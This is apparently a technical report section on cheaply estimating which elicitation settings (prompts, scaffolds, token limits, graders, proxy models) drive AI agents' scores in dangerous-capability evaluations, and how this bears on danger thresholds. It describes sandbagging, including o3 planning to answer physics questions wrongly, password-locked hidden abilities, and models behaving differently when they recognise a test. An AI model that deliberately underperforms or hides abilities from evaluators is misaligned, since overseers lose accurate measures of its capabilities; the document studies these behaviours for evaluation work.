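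Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, measured how much this knowledge matters for agents that search the web. They limited searches and page visits instead of tokens, and after every step they told some agents how many remained. With a limit of 10 uses per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of the questions in a difficult benchmark with these counts and 10.3% without them. It needed a limit of 100 to reach 12.6% without the counts, and at that limit it reached 14.6% with them. The gains from the counts are only about twice the reported uncertainty, but accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark tested at the limit of 100.

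Developers now write such prompts deliberately. One in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) gives the agent its token budget, reports the tokens left after each step and tells it to replan using that figure. The size of the resulting replay error is hard to guess from the model's general capability. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five leading agents could estimate the budget they still needed, and found a correlation of only about 0.35 between this skill and general capability.

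Evaluators can check for the problem by running a few configurations at a low limit and comparing the results with replayed scores. If the two disagree, the paired proxy scores have to come from real short runs, which requires extra runs. Mixing replayed scores with scores from real short runs would bias the correction. For example, if replayed scores averaged 5 points lower and the weight was 0.80, the corrected mean could be up to 4 points too high. An equal gap in every configuration would not change the variance shares, but a prompt that encourages planning probably changes how an agent responds to a stated limit, and therefore the size of the gap.

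Replay cannot estimate scores at token limits higher than those evaluators used. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) reports that many runs hit a limit of 5 million tokens and that some agents improved substantially when the researchers removed it. Other agents did poorly with most of their tokens unused, so a higher limit would not have helped them.

### A cheaper model

The fourth option runs the same tasks with the same token limit on a cheaper model, often a smaller one from the same company. *AgentAssay* proposes this for detecting when an update has made an agent worse, with a control variate as the correction.

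The proposal assumes a correlation of at least 0.6 between the two models and a cheap model that costs at most a tenth as much. It projects 2.4-fold savings at a correlation of 0.8 and 3.7-fold at 0.9. Peherstorfer and colleagues' formula gives only 1.4-fold and 1.9-fold when the cheap model costs a tenth as much. The published proof uses the square root of the cost ratio, so the projected savings are about right for a model that costs a hundredth as much. The proposal also uses the correlation as the weight in its correction, which is optimal only if the two models' results have equal variance.

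Variance shares also require a correlation between scores, whereas *AgentAssay* correlates "behavioral fingerprints", which summarize a run by features such as tools used, number of steps and cost. Two models could use the same tools for the same number of steps while only one of them finds the flag. The correlation of 0.82 in the paper's cost example is an assumption, and the experiments never test the cheap-model step separately. They couldn't have measured a correlation between scores because every model passed 100% of the time.

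Older evidence suggests that the effects of prompts transfer poorly between models. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as colons, spacing and capital letters, on 53 classification tasks. The formats' scores correlated only weakly between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, a different format gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals. The models are very old and the study did not test agents, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current evaluations.

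Newer results also suggest that a prompt's effect varies between models. Across the three prompts in the joint cyber test, Model E's and Model F's Intercode scores had a correlation of about 0.5, although three noisy pairs can't establish the true value. Chain-of-thought prompting shortened Model F's working time and lengthened Model E's. The ledger prompt in Benkraouda and colleagues' reverse-engineering tests helped one model and hurt another.

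Scaffold effects may transfer better, but the evidence is thin. In the τ-bench results from Zhang and colleagues, the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 have a correlation of 0.73 over four scaffolds. That would justify a proxy at a tenth of the cost, but all of the agreement comes from ReAct, the worst scaffold for both models. Over the other three, the correlation is zero. A cheap model may therefore help identify a bad scaffold but not help choose between decent ones. With one run of 15 tasks per score, chance could account for much of this pattern.

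### Scores near zero

Even if a setting affects both models in the same way, the cheap model's scores may be too low to show the effect. Suppose a better prompt multiplies the odds of success by 2.25 for both. The expensive model's score rises from 40% to 60%, while the cheap model's rises from 1% to 2.2%. On 40 equally difficult tasks, the cheap model would score zero in 67% of runs with the old prompt and in 41% with the new one. Its true scores are perfectly correlated with the expensive model's, but noise between runs limits the observed correlation to 0.23. At that correlation, even a free proxy would reduce the variance of the mean by only about 5%.

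If the cheap model fails every task in every configuration, its scores have no variance and provide no information about the settings. The correlation is then undefined, so evaluators can't calculate a weight. They might also mistake the zeros for evidence that prompts and scaffolds make no difference.

The other proxies can have the same floor effect. At 150,000 tokens, the success rate on Cybench in the joint test barely reached 5%, so a low token limit would have revealed almost nothing about the prompts. When Ndzomga kept only the hardest tasks, the average rank correlation fell to 0.64 and R-squared to −3.36. Only four of the 65 tasks in SciCode, the scientific programming benchmark, were in the middle range of difficulty. Random subsets of four SciCode tasks gave an average rank correlation of 0.36, and the worst subset gave −0.19.

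Evaluators can raise a short run's scores by increasing its token limit, but this reduces the saving. A weak model is harder to make useful as a proxy. Repeating its runs reduces the noise, but in the example above it would take about 11 runs per task to bring its noise variance down to the size of the prompt's effect. Easier tasks would raise its scores more quickly, but the prompt might affect those tasks differently.

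## Proxies that replace the evaluation with a different test

In a shortened run, the agent still does the task the evaluators want to measure. Other proxies measure something related instead: a quiz about hacking rather than a hacking task, a language model's grade rather than an expert's, or a model's score when working alone rather than what people can do with its help. These substitutions can save much more than a lower token limit does. But a setting may not exist in the substitute test, or may affect its scores differently.

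### Quizzes in place of agentic tasks

Quizzes mainly test knowledge, and each question takes one reply, while an agent may need hundreds of commands to finish a task. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which presents a set of biology tasks for agents, notes that expert-level quiz results don't show whether models can use that knowledge in multi-step work with tools. Leading models matched or beat human experts on its tasks, so the knowledge does seem to carry over, but settings may still affect quiz scores and agent scores differently.

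Many agentic settings have no counterpart in a quiz. There are no tools to take away, the model's memory never fills up, and a limit of 50 million tokens means nothing for a question that takes a few hundred. Suppose the proxy in the running example is a quiz, with no scaffold:

$$g = 70 + 8p + t$$

The expensive score is still *f* = 40 + 3*p* + 10*s* + *t* + 5*ps*. To estimate the scaffold's total effect, pick-freeze compares configurations that differ only in their scaffold. In the quiz these are the same configuration, so without run noise every difference is zero:

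$$\hat V_{T_s}^{\text{corr}} = \hat V^{f}_{T_s,n} + \alpha\,(0 - 0) = \hat V^{f}_{T_s,n}$$

When a setting is missing from the quiz, the estimate of its effect comes entirely from the expensive runs, however many times the evaluators run the quiz. They should also reuse one quiz result for configurations that differ only in that setting, because running the quiz twice would replace a difference of zero with noise. Reusing results also saves money. With four settings, two of them missing from the quiz, each pick-freeze row takes four quiz runs instead of six.

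The quiz can improve the estimate of the scaffold's main effect, but only by providing information about the prompts, since it provides none about the scaffold itself. Pick-freeze estimates this effect from pairs of scores that share only the scaffold. In a small sample, too many of those pairs may also have the same prompt by chance, which raises the estimate on both the quiz and the full evaluation. The correction can use the quiz scores to remove some of this error. The correlation is 0.36 here, so a quiz at 1% of the cost would reduce the variance of the estimate by about 6%.

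Missing settings also limit how well a quiz can track the overall score. If *x_Q* stands for the settings that exist in the quiz, then

$$\rho^2 \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[f \mid x_Q])}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

In the example, the prompt and the temperature explain (9 + 1)/135, or 7.4%, of the variance without the scaffold. No quiz can therefore have a correlation above 0.27 with the expensive score, however good its questions are. Even a quiz with that correlation, at 1% of the cost, would reduce the variance of the mean by only about 2%.

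The quiz is more useful for settings it includes. Its correlation for the prompt's total effect is 0.63, the same as for the earlier proxy. It works even better if evaluators have already chosen the full scaffold, where the expensive score is 50 + 8*p* + *t* and the quiz tracks it perfectly. In the plain scaffold, the score is 30 − 2*p* + *t* and the correlation is −0.83, so evaluators who chose a prompt by its quiz score would choose the wrong one. Emmenegger and colleagues mention a method by Fisch and colleagues that sets a separate weight for each part of the population. Here the weights would be 1 for the full scaffold and −0.23 for the plain one, but evaluators need paired runs in both scaffolds to find them.

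#### The Elicitation Game

A technique that applies to both kinds of test may still work on only one of them. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and trained some of them in a way that made the ability harder to recover. They then tried to recover it without the password, using prompts, fine-tuning (further training) and steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs.

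On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability in both kinds of model, while steering failed. When the task was to write code, only fine-tuning recovered it in the more robust models. The technique that mattered therefore depended on the type of test. These invented scores have the same pattern:

| Technique | Multiple-choice score | Coding score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 10 |
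| Better prompt | 70 | 10 |
| Fine-tuning | 70 | 50 |
| Both | 70 | 50 |

The prompt's total-effect index is 67% on the quiz and zero on the coding test, even though the two columns have a correlation of 0.58, which looks good enough for a proxy. An evaluator who used the quiz to decide where to spend effort would work on the prompt, which has no effect on the coding score.

Unlike the settings discussed so far, fine-tuning changes the model itself. But an evaluator who varied only prompts would see coding scores of 10 throughout, and might conclude that the model couldn't code. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning where possible for this reason. Their models had hidden abilities by design, and an ordinary model may not show such a clean split. Still, *Safety Under Scaffolding* shows, through the effect of answer format, that ordinary models can also respond to the type of test.

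### Automated graders

Some evaluations are expensive to mark as well as to run. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people without expertise wrote plans for hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two technical and two operational experts marked each plan, and more experts joined when the marks were too far apart. The roughly 700 plans therefore required at least 2,800 expert assessments. Gupta and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do a first round of marking for experts to check, but warn that this needs careful calibration against fully human marking.

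Like any proxy, a grader distorts the attribution when its error depends on a setting, but not when it overrates every answer equally. For example, a grader might favour long answers, and a planning prompt might make answers longer without making them better. Suppose experts give an average of 50 with either a terse prompt or the planning prompt, while the grader gives 55 with the terse prompt and 65 with the planning one. The grader's scores are 10 points too high on average. Subtracting 10 from each leaves 45 and 55, so the prompt appears to have a main-effect variance of 25. If the scaffold's true variance is 100, the prompt would get 20% of the total when it should get none.

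Correcting the Sobol' numerators avoids this bias, but the evaluators lose precision, since the grader knows nothing about how the prompt affects expert marks.

Answer length can easily differ between the conditions of a study. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with access to language models wrote answers that were about 38 words longer and slightly less clear than those of novices without it. A grader that scored longer answers higher would have exaggerated the models' benefit on written answers.

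#### Borrowing from other configurations

Pooling scarce expert marks across configurations to estimate the grader's errors can bias the results. Emmenegger and colleagues studied this problem with 72 comparisons between chatbot answers, collecting five human ratings for each of 40 pairs of answers per comparison (14,400 ratings in all). They warn that sharing one average correction gives biased results if the grader's errors differ even mildly between comparisons. Correcting the result again within each comparison removes the bias, but it also cancels out the shared correction, so pooling the data brings no benefit.

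Evaluators can still borrow the curve that relates the grader's marks to the human ones. If humans have marked *n* of *N* items, the largest possible reduction in the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)S_Y^2\,(R^2 - \rho^2)$$

where *S_Y²* is the variance of the human marks, *ρ²* is the share of it that a straight line through the grader's marks explains, and *R²* is the share that the best curve explains. With a correlation of 0.7, a straight line explains 49%. If a curve explained 60%, the unexplained part would fall from 51% to 40%, making the variance about a fifth smaller. With a straight relationship, the two shares are equal and the gain is zero.

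An evaluator could treat each configuration as one comparison, learn the curve from the other configurations and correct it with the configuration's own expert marks. A curve learned from short answers may fit long ones badly, but the final correction keeps the poor fit from biasing the estimate. Emmenegger and colleagues also offer a version that mixes a shared curve with a local one. It works better when comparisons differ but needs more marks to become stable.

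Emmenegger and colleagues also checked their confidence intervals by treating GPT-5 mini's ratings as the truth and using GPT-4o mini as the cheap grader. With few trusted ratings, the intervals from all the methods missed the true value too often, mainly because the same ratings were used to set the weight on the cheap grader's ratings and to estimate the error. Fixing the weight at 1 improved the intervals, and they did this for the human ratings as well. With only 20 expensive runs, it is probably best to fix the weight at 1 if the grader's ratings are on roughly the right scale, or to set it from separate data.

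#### Graders that change

Evaluators often improve an automated grader while they use it. *Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods for combining cheap and expensive measurements usually assume that the cheap one has a fixed bias, which isn't true of a grader that evaluators keep recalibrating. Changing the grader between the paired runs and the rest biases the correction in the same way as mixing replayed scores with real short runs. If the grader was 10 points too generous on the paired runs but only 4 on the rest, a weight of 1 would make the corrected score 6 points too low. Evaluators can avoid this by marking every run again with the final version, which is cheap compared with rerunning the agent.

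Even fixed marking rules can be wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a scoring bug that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16% on one benchmark, and an overly strict tolerance that understated Claude Opus 4.5's by 17% on another. The paper recommends logging the grader's input, marking guide and decision. Evaluators could use those logs to check whether the grader errs more often in some configurations than in others.

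### Studies of what people can do

The most expensive evaluations measure uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model's help than without it. Trials from 2025 and 2026 give several reasons to doubt that testing the model alone could replace these studies.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that represented steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading AI models as well as the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without AI. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models for their strong quiz results. One of them, OpenAI's o3, had beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an evaluation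 organisation whose researcher helped run the trial.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices many of the same models but tested the novices only on computer-based tasks. On the virology quiz, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Across all the tests, access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, which raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. So AI models of the same generation helped novices outscore experts without AI on a quiz about laboratory work, but made no clear difference to how many novices could finish the work.

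The gap may be smaller than it looks. Only nine people in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks, a severe floor effect, and the trial had just a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the easier task of growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The number of steps completed would therefore be a better target for a study of settings than a completion rate near zero.

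#### People as part of the configuration

Even on a quiz, a model's own score is a poor guide to what a person will achieve with it:

| Test | Model alone | Novice with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.1% | 41.3% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 49.2% | 25.3% |
| LAB-Bench | 60.5% | 42.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.7% | 27.8% |

On two of the four tests, novices would have done much better by copying the model's answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, they did better than the models alone, though some had found its questions posted online.

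Participants in a human study also write their own prompts, so an evaluator who could choose a terse or a planning prompt for a quiz can't make a novice ask the right follow-up question in week six. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the laboratory trial's transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models coped badly with poor prompts and often gave wrong advice. The original analysis counted 56 participants with AI as having picked suitable materials for one task, but their notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so lack of manual skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the prompt may matter less in a new trial.

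The quality of a model's instructions isn't a reliable proxy either. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, experts rated the instructions as expert-level or better in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological ones, but only the radiological plans showed an improvement over internet access that met the study's criteria. After the developers added safeguards, the model no longer crossed the thresholds when retested.

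These were written plans, which are a proxy for action. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar trial that compared novices using its model with novices using Kimi K3. The trial had few participants, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests and laboratory studies, and recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately.

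*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 scored about 35% on the virology quiz and raised experts' scores for written protocols 1.82-fold. Its successor, Opus 4.5, scored about 38% and raised them 1.97-fold. Both measures rose, but two models are too few to establish how they are related, and the comparison doesn't test changes in settings.

#### Chatbots and agents in cyber trials

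*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a cyberattack trial for UK AISI with 157 people, half of them with AI chatbots. The effects of AI on completing whole attacks were mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks.

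The researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts required no real knowledge of hacking, so a person who can install the software can now solve challenges that technically skilled people with a 2025 chatbot could not.

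The agent had both newer models and a better scaffold, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. But it does show that a human study can measure the wrong configuration. If attackers will let an agent do the work, the agent's score is closer to what the evaluation is meant to measure than the success rate of people typing questions into a chatbot. Because the agent solved every challenge, its scores on them have no variance to explain.

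#### The cost of varying settings with people

None of these trials varied elicitation settings systematically, so they can't provide a correlation across settings. A trial that did would be expensive. METR puts the cost of the laboratory study at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, giving each of the running example's eight configurations its own group of 77 people would cost about $7.6 million. The actual cost would be lower, because METR says most of the costs are fixed and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there.

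Run noise would also be severe. If 5% of people succeed, the completion rate in a group of 77 has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the true rate varied across settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, even a proxy that measured it exactly would have a correlation of only 0.63 with the observed rates. Quizzes can also be expensive to create, though rerunning an existing one costs very little. METR estimates that the virology quiz cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million.

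### Test recognition and refusals

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. A quiz looks much more like a test than a long session on a computer network does, so a prompt could affect the two differently even if the model has the same ability in both. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared 37 open models and found that their tendency to label something as a test mostly followed the benchmark's format. This tendency was only weakly related to other measures of awareness.

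The same paper added a statement to the system prompt that the model was being tested. This helped weak models and hurt strong instruction-tuned ones, so a weak model used as a proxy for a strong one would show the opposite effect. The proxy could still be useful if its tuned weight turned negative, provided the other settings didn't pull in the opposite direction. A weight of 1 would make the estimate less precise than using no proxy.

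It is less clear how often recognising a test changes a model's capability scores. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. It cites Li and colleagues, who found that models were more sensitive to safety evaluations than to capability evaluations, and Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that a model's explicit statements that it was being tested had little effect on its benchmark behaviour. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure ability, but their subject matter could make them look like safety tests.

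Refusals are easier to observe and can reverse the apparent effect of a setting. Kirgis and colleagues note that evaluations often count refusals as failures, including "soft" refusals in which the agent just stops working. Suppose a planning prompt raises an agent's success rate on tasks it attempts from 40% to 50%, but also makes it write out the purpose of the attack, and it then refuses 30% of the time. Its score falls from 40% to 35%, and an evaluator who looked only at that score would conclude that planning makes the agent less able. On a quiz where the model never refuses, the same prompt raises the score from 60% to 70%.

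The refusals may come from the provider's safety filter rather than the model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested biology agents in several scaffolds and found that, for most pairs of model and scaffold, the filter blocked more requests than the model declined. Such a filter can react to technical vocabulary, so a more detailed prompt might trigger it more often. The human studies also differed in how much safeguards affected participants. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, while half of the AI users in the cyber trial met refusals. In the study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

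Evaluators who want to measure ability should therefore run the proxy and the full evaluation with the same access, preferably with safeguards off. If they can't turn the safeguards off, they can record refusals separately and calculate variance shares for those too. Dropping the refused attempts is risky because they may be the most dangerous or difficult ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) measures refusals with matched prompts that have the same framing but different biological targets. Keeping the target fixed and changing the framing instead would show how much a prompt setting affects refusals.

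The correction can't help if a model deliberately underperforms on the full evaluation, even when the quiz score is closer to its true ability. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should deliberately answer some incorrectly. The score alone would suggest a lack of knowledge, and only the transcript shows that o3 planned to give wrong answers.

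## Variance shares, best-case scores and danger thresholds

An evaluator cannot determine whether a model is dangerous from variance shares alone, even if they are exact. The shares measure how scores spread around an average, while a safety decision usually depends on the highest score an attacker could reach, or on whether that score crosses a threshold. Attackers do not choose their scaffolds at random, and in the eight-score example an attacker who finds the right prompt and scaffold gets 59, well above the mean of 40.

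The objection is strongest when the average and the best case depend on different settings. If a company sets a danger threshold of 50, only the two configurations with both the planning prompt and the full scaffold reach it, scoring 57 and 59. The prompt's main-effect index is only 6.7%, so an evaluator might put little work into prompts. But the model never scores above 43 with the terse prompt, so an evaluator who used only that prompt would see no score above the threshold and could judge the model safe.

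### Dividing the variance of a yes-or-no result

Engineers have the same problem when they study rare failures. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, explain that analysing a system's ordinary output may reveal little about why it fails. The usual remedy is target sensitivity analysis, in which engineers replace the output with an indicator (1 if the output crosses the threshold and 0 otherwise) and calculate the indicator's Sobol' indices.

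With a threshold of 50, the indicator in the example is

$$h = \frac{1+p}{2}\cdot\frac{1+s}{2} = \frac14 + \frac{p}{4} + \frac{s}{4} + \frac{ps}{4}$$

The last three terms each have a variance of 1/16. They add up to 3/16, the variance of any yes-or-no result that is "yes" a quarter of the time (¼ × ¾). The prompt, the scaffold and their interaction therefore each account for one third of the variance. The prompt's main-effect index rises from 6.7% to 33.3%, and temperature's falls to zero.

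Moving the threshold changes the shares again. Each cell gives the main-effect index, then the total-effect index:

| Quantity analysed | Configurations that reach it | Prompt | Scaffold | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score itself | – | 6.7%, 25.2% | 74.1%, 92.6% | 0.7%, 0.7% |
| Reaching 40 | 4 of 8 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Reaching 42 | 3 of 8 | 6.7%, 26.7% | 60%, 80% | 6.7%, 26.7% |
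| Reaching 50 | 2 of 8 | 33.3%, 66.7% | 33.3%, 66.7% | 0%, 0% |
| Reaching 58 | 1 of 8 | 14.3%, 57.1% | 14.3%, 57.1% | 14.3%, 57.1% |

Temperature changes the score by at most 2 points, yet it matters as much as the other two settings when the threshold is 58. An evaluator who wants threshold shares needs to know exactly where the threshold is, and should check whether the answer stays the same when the threshold moves by a few points.

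Run noise is also harder to remove from a yes-or-no indicator of crossing a threshold than from a score. On 40 equally difficult tasks, a configuration with a true score of 43 reaches a threshold of 50 in about 23% of single runs, while one with a true score of 57 misses it in about 15%. Averaging many yes-or-no results gives the chance that a single run crosses the threshold, not whether the true score does. Averaging the scores before comparing them with the threshold is better. With ten runs per task, the weaker configuration's average would cross by luck less than 1% of the time.

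### The cost of rare crossings

In a larger grid, dangerous configurations may be much rarer than one in four. Monteiro and colleagues' rule of thumb for random sampling is that estimating a crossing probability of about 10⁻ʳ to within 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² runs. For a threshold that 1% of configurations cross, this means 10,000 runs, or $1.6 million at the earlier price of $163 per run. That money would cover only estimating how often configurations cross the threshold, not dividing the variance.

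The shares also become less informative. If there are four settings with three options each, and a model crosses the threshold only when every setting has its one right option, then one configuration in 81 crosses. Each setting has a main-effect index of 2.5% and a total-effect index of 67.5%, so about 90% of the variance comes from interactions. These figures correctly show that every setting has to be right at once, but they give no reason to start with one setting rather than another.

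Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2012) encountered this problem in *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, using a version of the Ishigami function that crossed its threshold about 0.6% of the time. After 500,000 runs, the three main-effect indices were between 1% and 7% and the total-effect indices between 68% and 93%. They concluded that the method could not tell the inputs apart. On another test function, which crossed its threshold about 1.4% of the time, the method correctly gave an irrelevant input a total effect of zero. Threshold shares can therefore still identify settings that have no effect, even when they cannot rank the others.

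Engineers reduce the cost by steering their runs towards the failure region and then working from the failures alone. If *P* is the probability of crossing, the main-effect index of a setting is

$$S_i = \frac{P}{1-P}\,\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{\text{frequency of the option among crossings}}{\text{its usual frequency}}\right)$$

In the example, *P* is ¼. The planning prompt appears in all the crossings but only half of all configurations, so its ratio is 2. The terse prompt's ratio is 0. These ratios have a variance of 1, and multiplying by (¼)/(¾) gives one third, as before. According to *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples* (2023), such a calculation takes almost no extra computation once the failure samples have been collected, but it works well for total effects only when there are few inputs.

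However, the crossings must be a representative sample. Evaluators who stopped after finding the configuration that scores 59 would see the high temperature in 100% of their crossings and would also attribute a third of the variance to temperature, although its true share is zero.

### Searching for the best configuration

Finding out whether a model can reach 50 at all costs less than finding out how often it does. If 1% of configurations cross the threshold, testing about 300 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, for roughly $49,000. A search that uses earlier results to choose later configurations may need far fewer tests. One confirmed crossing is enough to show that the model can reach 50, and evaluators do not need to know which setting caused it.

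Failing to find a configuration that crosses the danger threshold proves much less than finding one. If 300 randomly drawn configurations all stay below the threshold, an evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of configurations cross it, but an attacker needs only one that does.

A proxy can guide the search for high-scoring configurations even when its variance shares are very wrong. The proxy used to introduce the correction method greatly overstated the prompt's share, yet its two highest scores, 81 and 83, come from the same two configurations that reach 50 on the full evaluation. Evaluators who ran the proxy's top two configurations in full would therefore find both. They would have to use only the proxy's ranking and ignore its absolute scores, which are above 50 for every configuration. Not every proxy would work, because one with a low token limit would not show the benefit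 of the memory-compression tool from the earlier example, which added 20 points only in long runs.

Picking the best configuration from a search also tends to overstate its score. If 108 configurations all had a true score of 40 on the 40-task evaluation, the best of 108 single runs would typically score about 60. Rerunning the winner removes this bias, but the winner may also suit those particular tasks unusually well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends tuning the settings on 70–80% of the tasks and keeping the rest for the final score. It calls failing to separate the two sets "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. This is hard to do with a small suite. A 40-task suite would leave perhaps ten tasks for the final score, and a single run on ten equally difficult tasks has a standard error of about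 16 points.

### What to search, fix and report

Variance shares are more useful for planning this search than for replacing it. A setting with a large total effect is worth testing with many options, while one with a small total effect can usually stay fixed. In the example, fixing temperature halves the number of configurations and lowers the best score only from 59 to 57.

Developers who tune machine-learning models use variance shares in the same way. Watanabe, Bansal and Hutter (2023), in *PED-ANOVA*, show that the settings that matter most over the whole range may not matter among the best performers. In one of their test functions, the most important of four inputs overall was the least important near the optimum. Similarly, the top four of the eight scores all use the full scaffold, so within that group the scaffold explains none of the variance, the prompt explains 98.5% and temperature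 explains 1.5%. Watanabe and colleagues recommend calculating shares within the top group as well, because a dominant setting can hide the effects of the others.

Restricting the analysis this way needs care when one setting exists only under another. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (Baba, Ozaki and Watanabe, 2026) proves that the original method then credits the dependent setting with some of the parent setting's importance, so even an inactive setting can appear to matter. The conditional version counts only the variation within each choice of the parent setting. For a memory option that exists only in the full scaffold, evaluators would compare memory on with memory off inside that scaffold.

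A setting with a small total effect can also produce a large gain in a few combinations of the other settings. Suppose a retry rule adds 20 points, but only in one of every 50 combinations. Its total-effect variance is 100/50, or 2 squared points. In an evaluation with a total variance of about 135, that is 1.5%, and an evaluator would reasonably leave the rule off. If that one combination is the best, the model's true ceiling is 20 points higher than the score the search finds. Evaluators can guard against this by starting from the best configuration they find and changing the fixed settings one at a time. This would catch the retry rule, though not a gain that requires two fixed settings to change together.

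Settings with large total effects also belong in the published report, since readers cannot interpret a score without them. Academic papers rarely give enough detail. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, education, coding and other fields, and obtained readable full text for 4,766. Of these, 71.9% stated the prompting strategy where it applied. Only 21.2% of those testing reasoning models said whether reasoning was on, and only 5.6% of those testing tool-capable models disclosed tool use. Of the 3,052 papers whose applicable settings could be determined, 36 disclosed all of them. A language model extracted this information, so the percentages contain some error, but only an enormous error would change the conclusion that papers rarely report enough detail.

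The audit also found that the median paper's main model was 10.45 points behind the best available on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score on which GPT-5 has 150. For most papers, this figure assumes testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 usable papers that gave a testing date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. None of these figures describes dangerous-capability evaluations, where evaluators usually have more reason to use strong models and good scaffolds.

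### When elicitation supports a claim about risk

Calling a model safe because its best score was 43 assumes that nobody else will get a higher score from it. Redwood Research divides this assumption into one claim about people and one about the model.

The claim about people, that no attacker will get more out of the model than the evaluators' red team did, depends on comparing their skill and labour. Redwood's example uses a team of 100 full-time contractors to represent lone-wolf terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. The team doesn't have to outdo every researcher who publishes scaffolds, because it can use the same publications. But the claim goes out of date as scaffolds improve, so the developer has to repeat the tests. The developer can respond to a worse result only while it keeps the model on its own secure servers.

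Variance shares can help an outsider judge this claim. If the prompt's total effect on whether the score crosses the threshold is two-thirds and the red team tried only two prompts, an attacker willing to try fifty has a clear chance of finding a more effective one. Trying only two temperatures would be much less worrying.

The claim about the model is that it will not perform better in use than it did in the test. Redwood thinks prompting can support this claim if the developer lists the ways the model might underperform, trains most of them away by teaching it to help with any request, and shows that the rest are unlikely. The hardest to rule out is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on the few tasks that matter most. Redwood judged the models of the time incapable of sandbagging in such a targeted way, but that is harder to assume now, given the case described earlier in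 which o3 planned to give wrong answers on a test. A developer who can't assume it needs to fine-tune the model on tasks similar to those in the evaluation. Even that can fail if there are too few examples, or if human demonstrations teach the model a worse strategy than the one it would have used.

AISI designed its elicitation protocol to test models at the upper limit of their abilities. Researchers following it should set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures, exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, and share both negative and positive results. AISI also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different skills, knowledge and computing resources. In the example, an attacker limited to the plain scaffold could reach 33, while one able to build the full scaffold could reach 59. These two attackers need separate best-case scores, and variance shares averaged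 over both would not describe either one.

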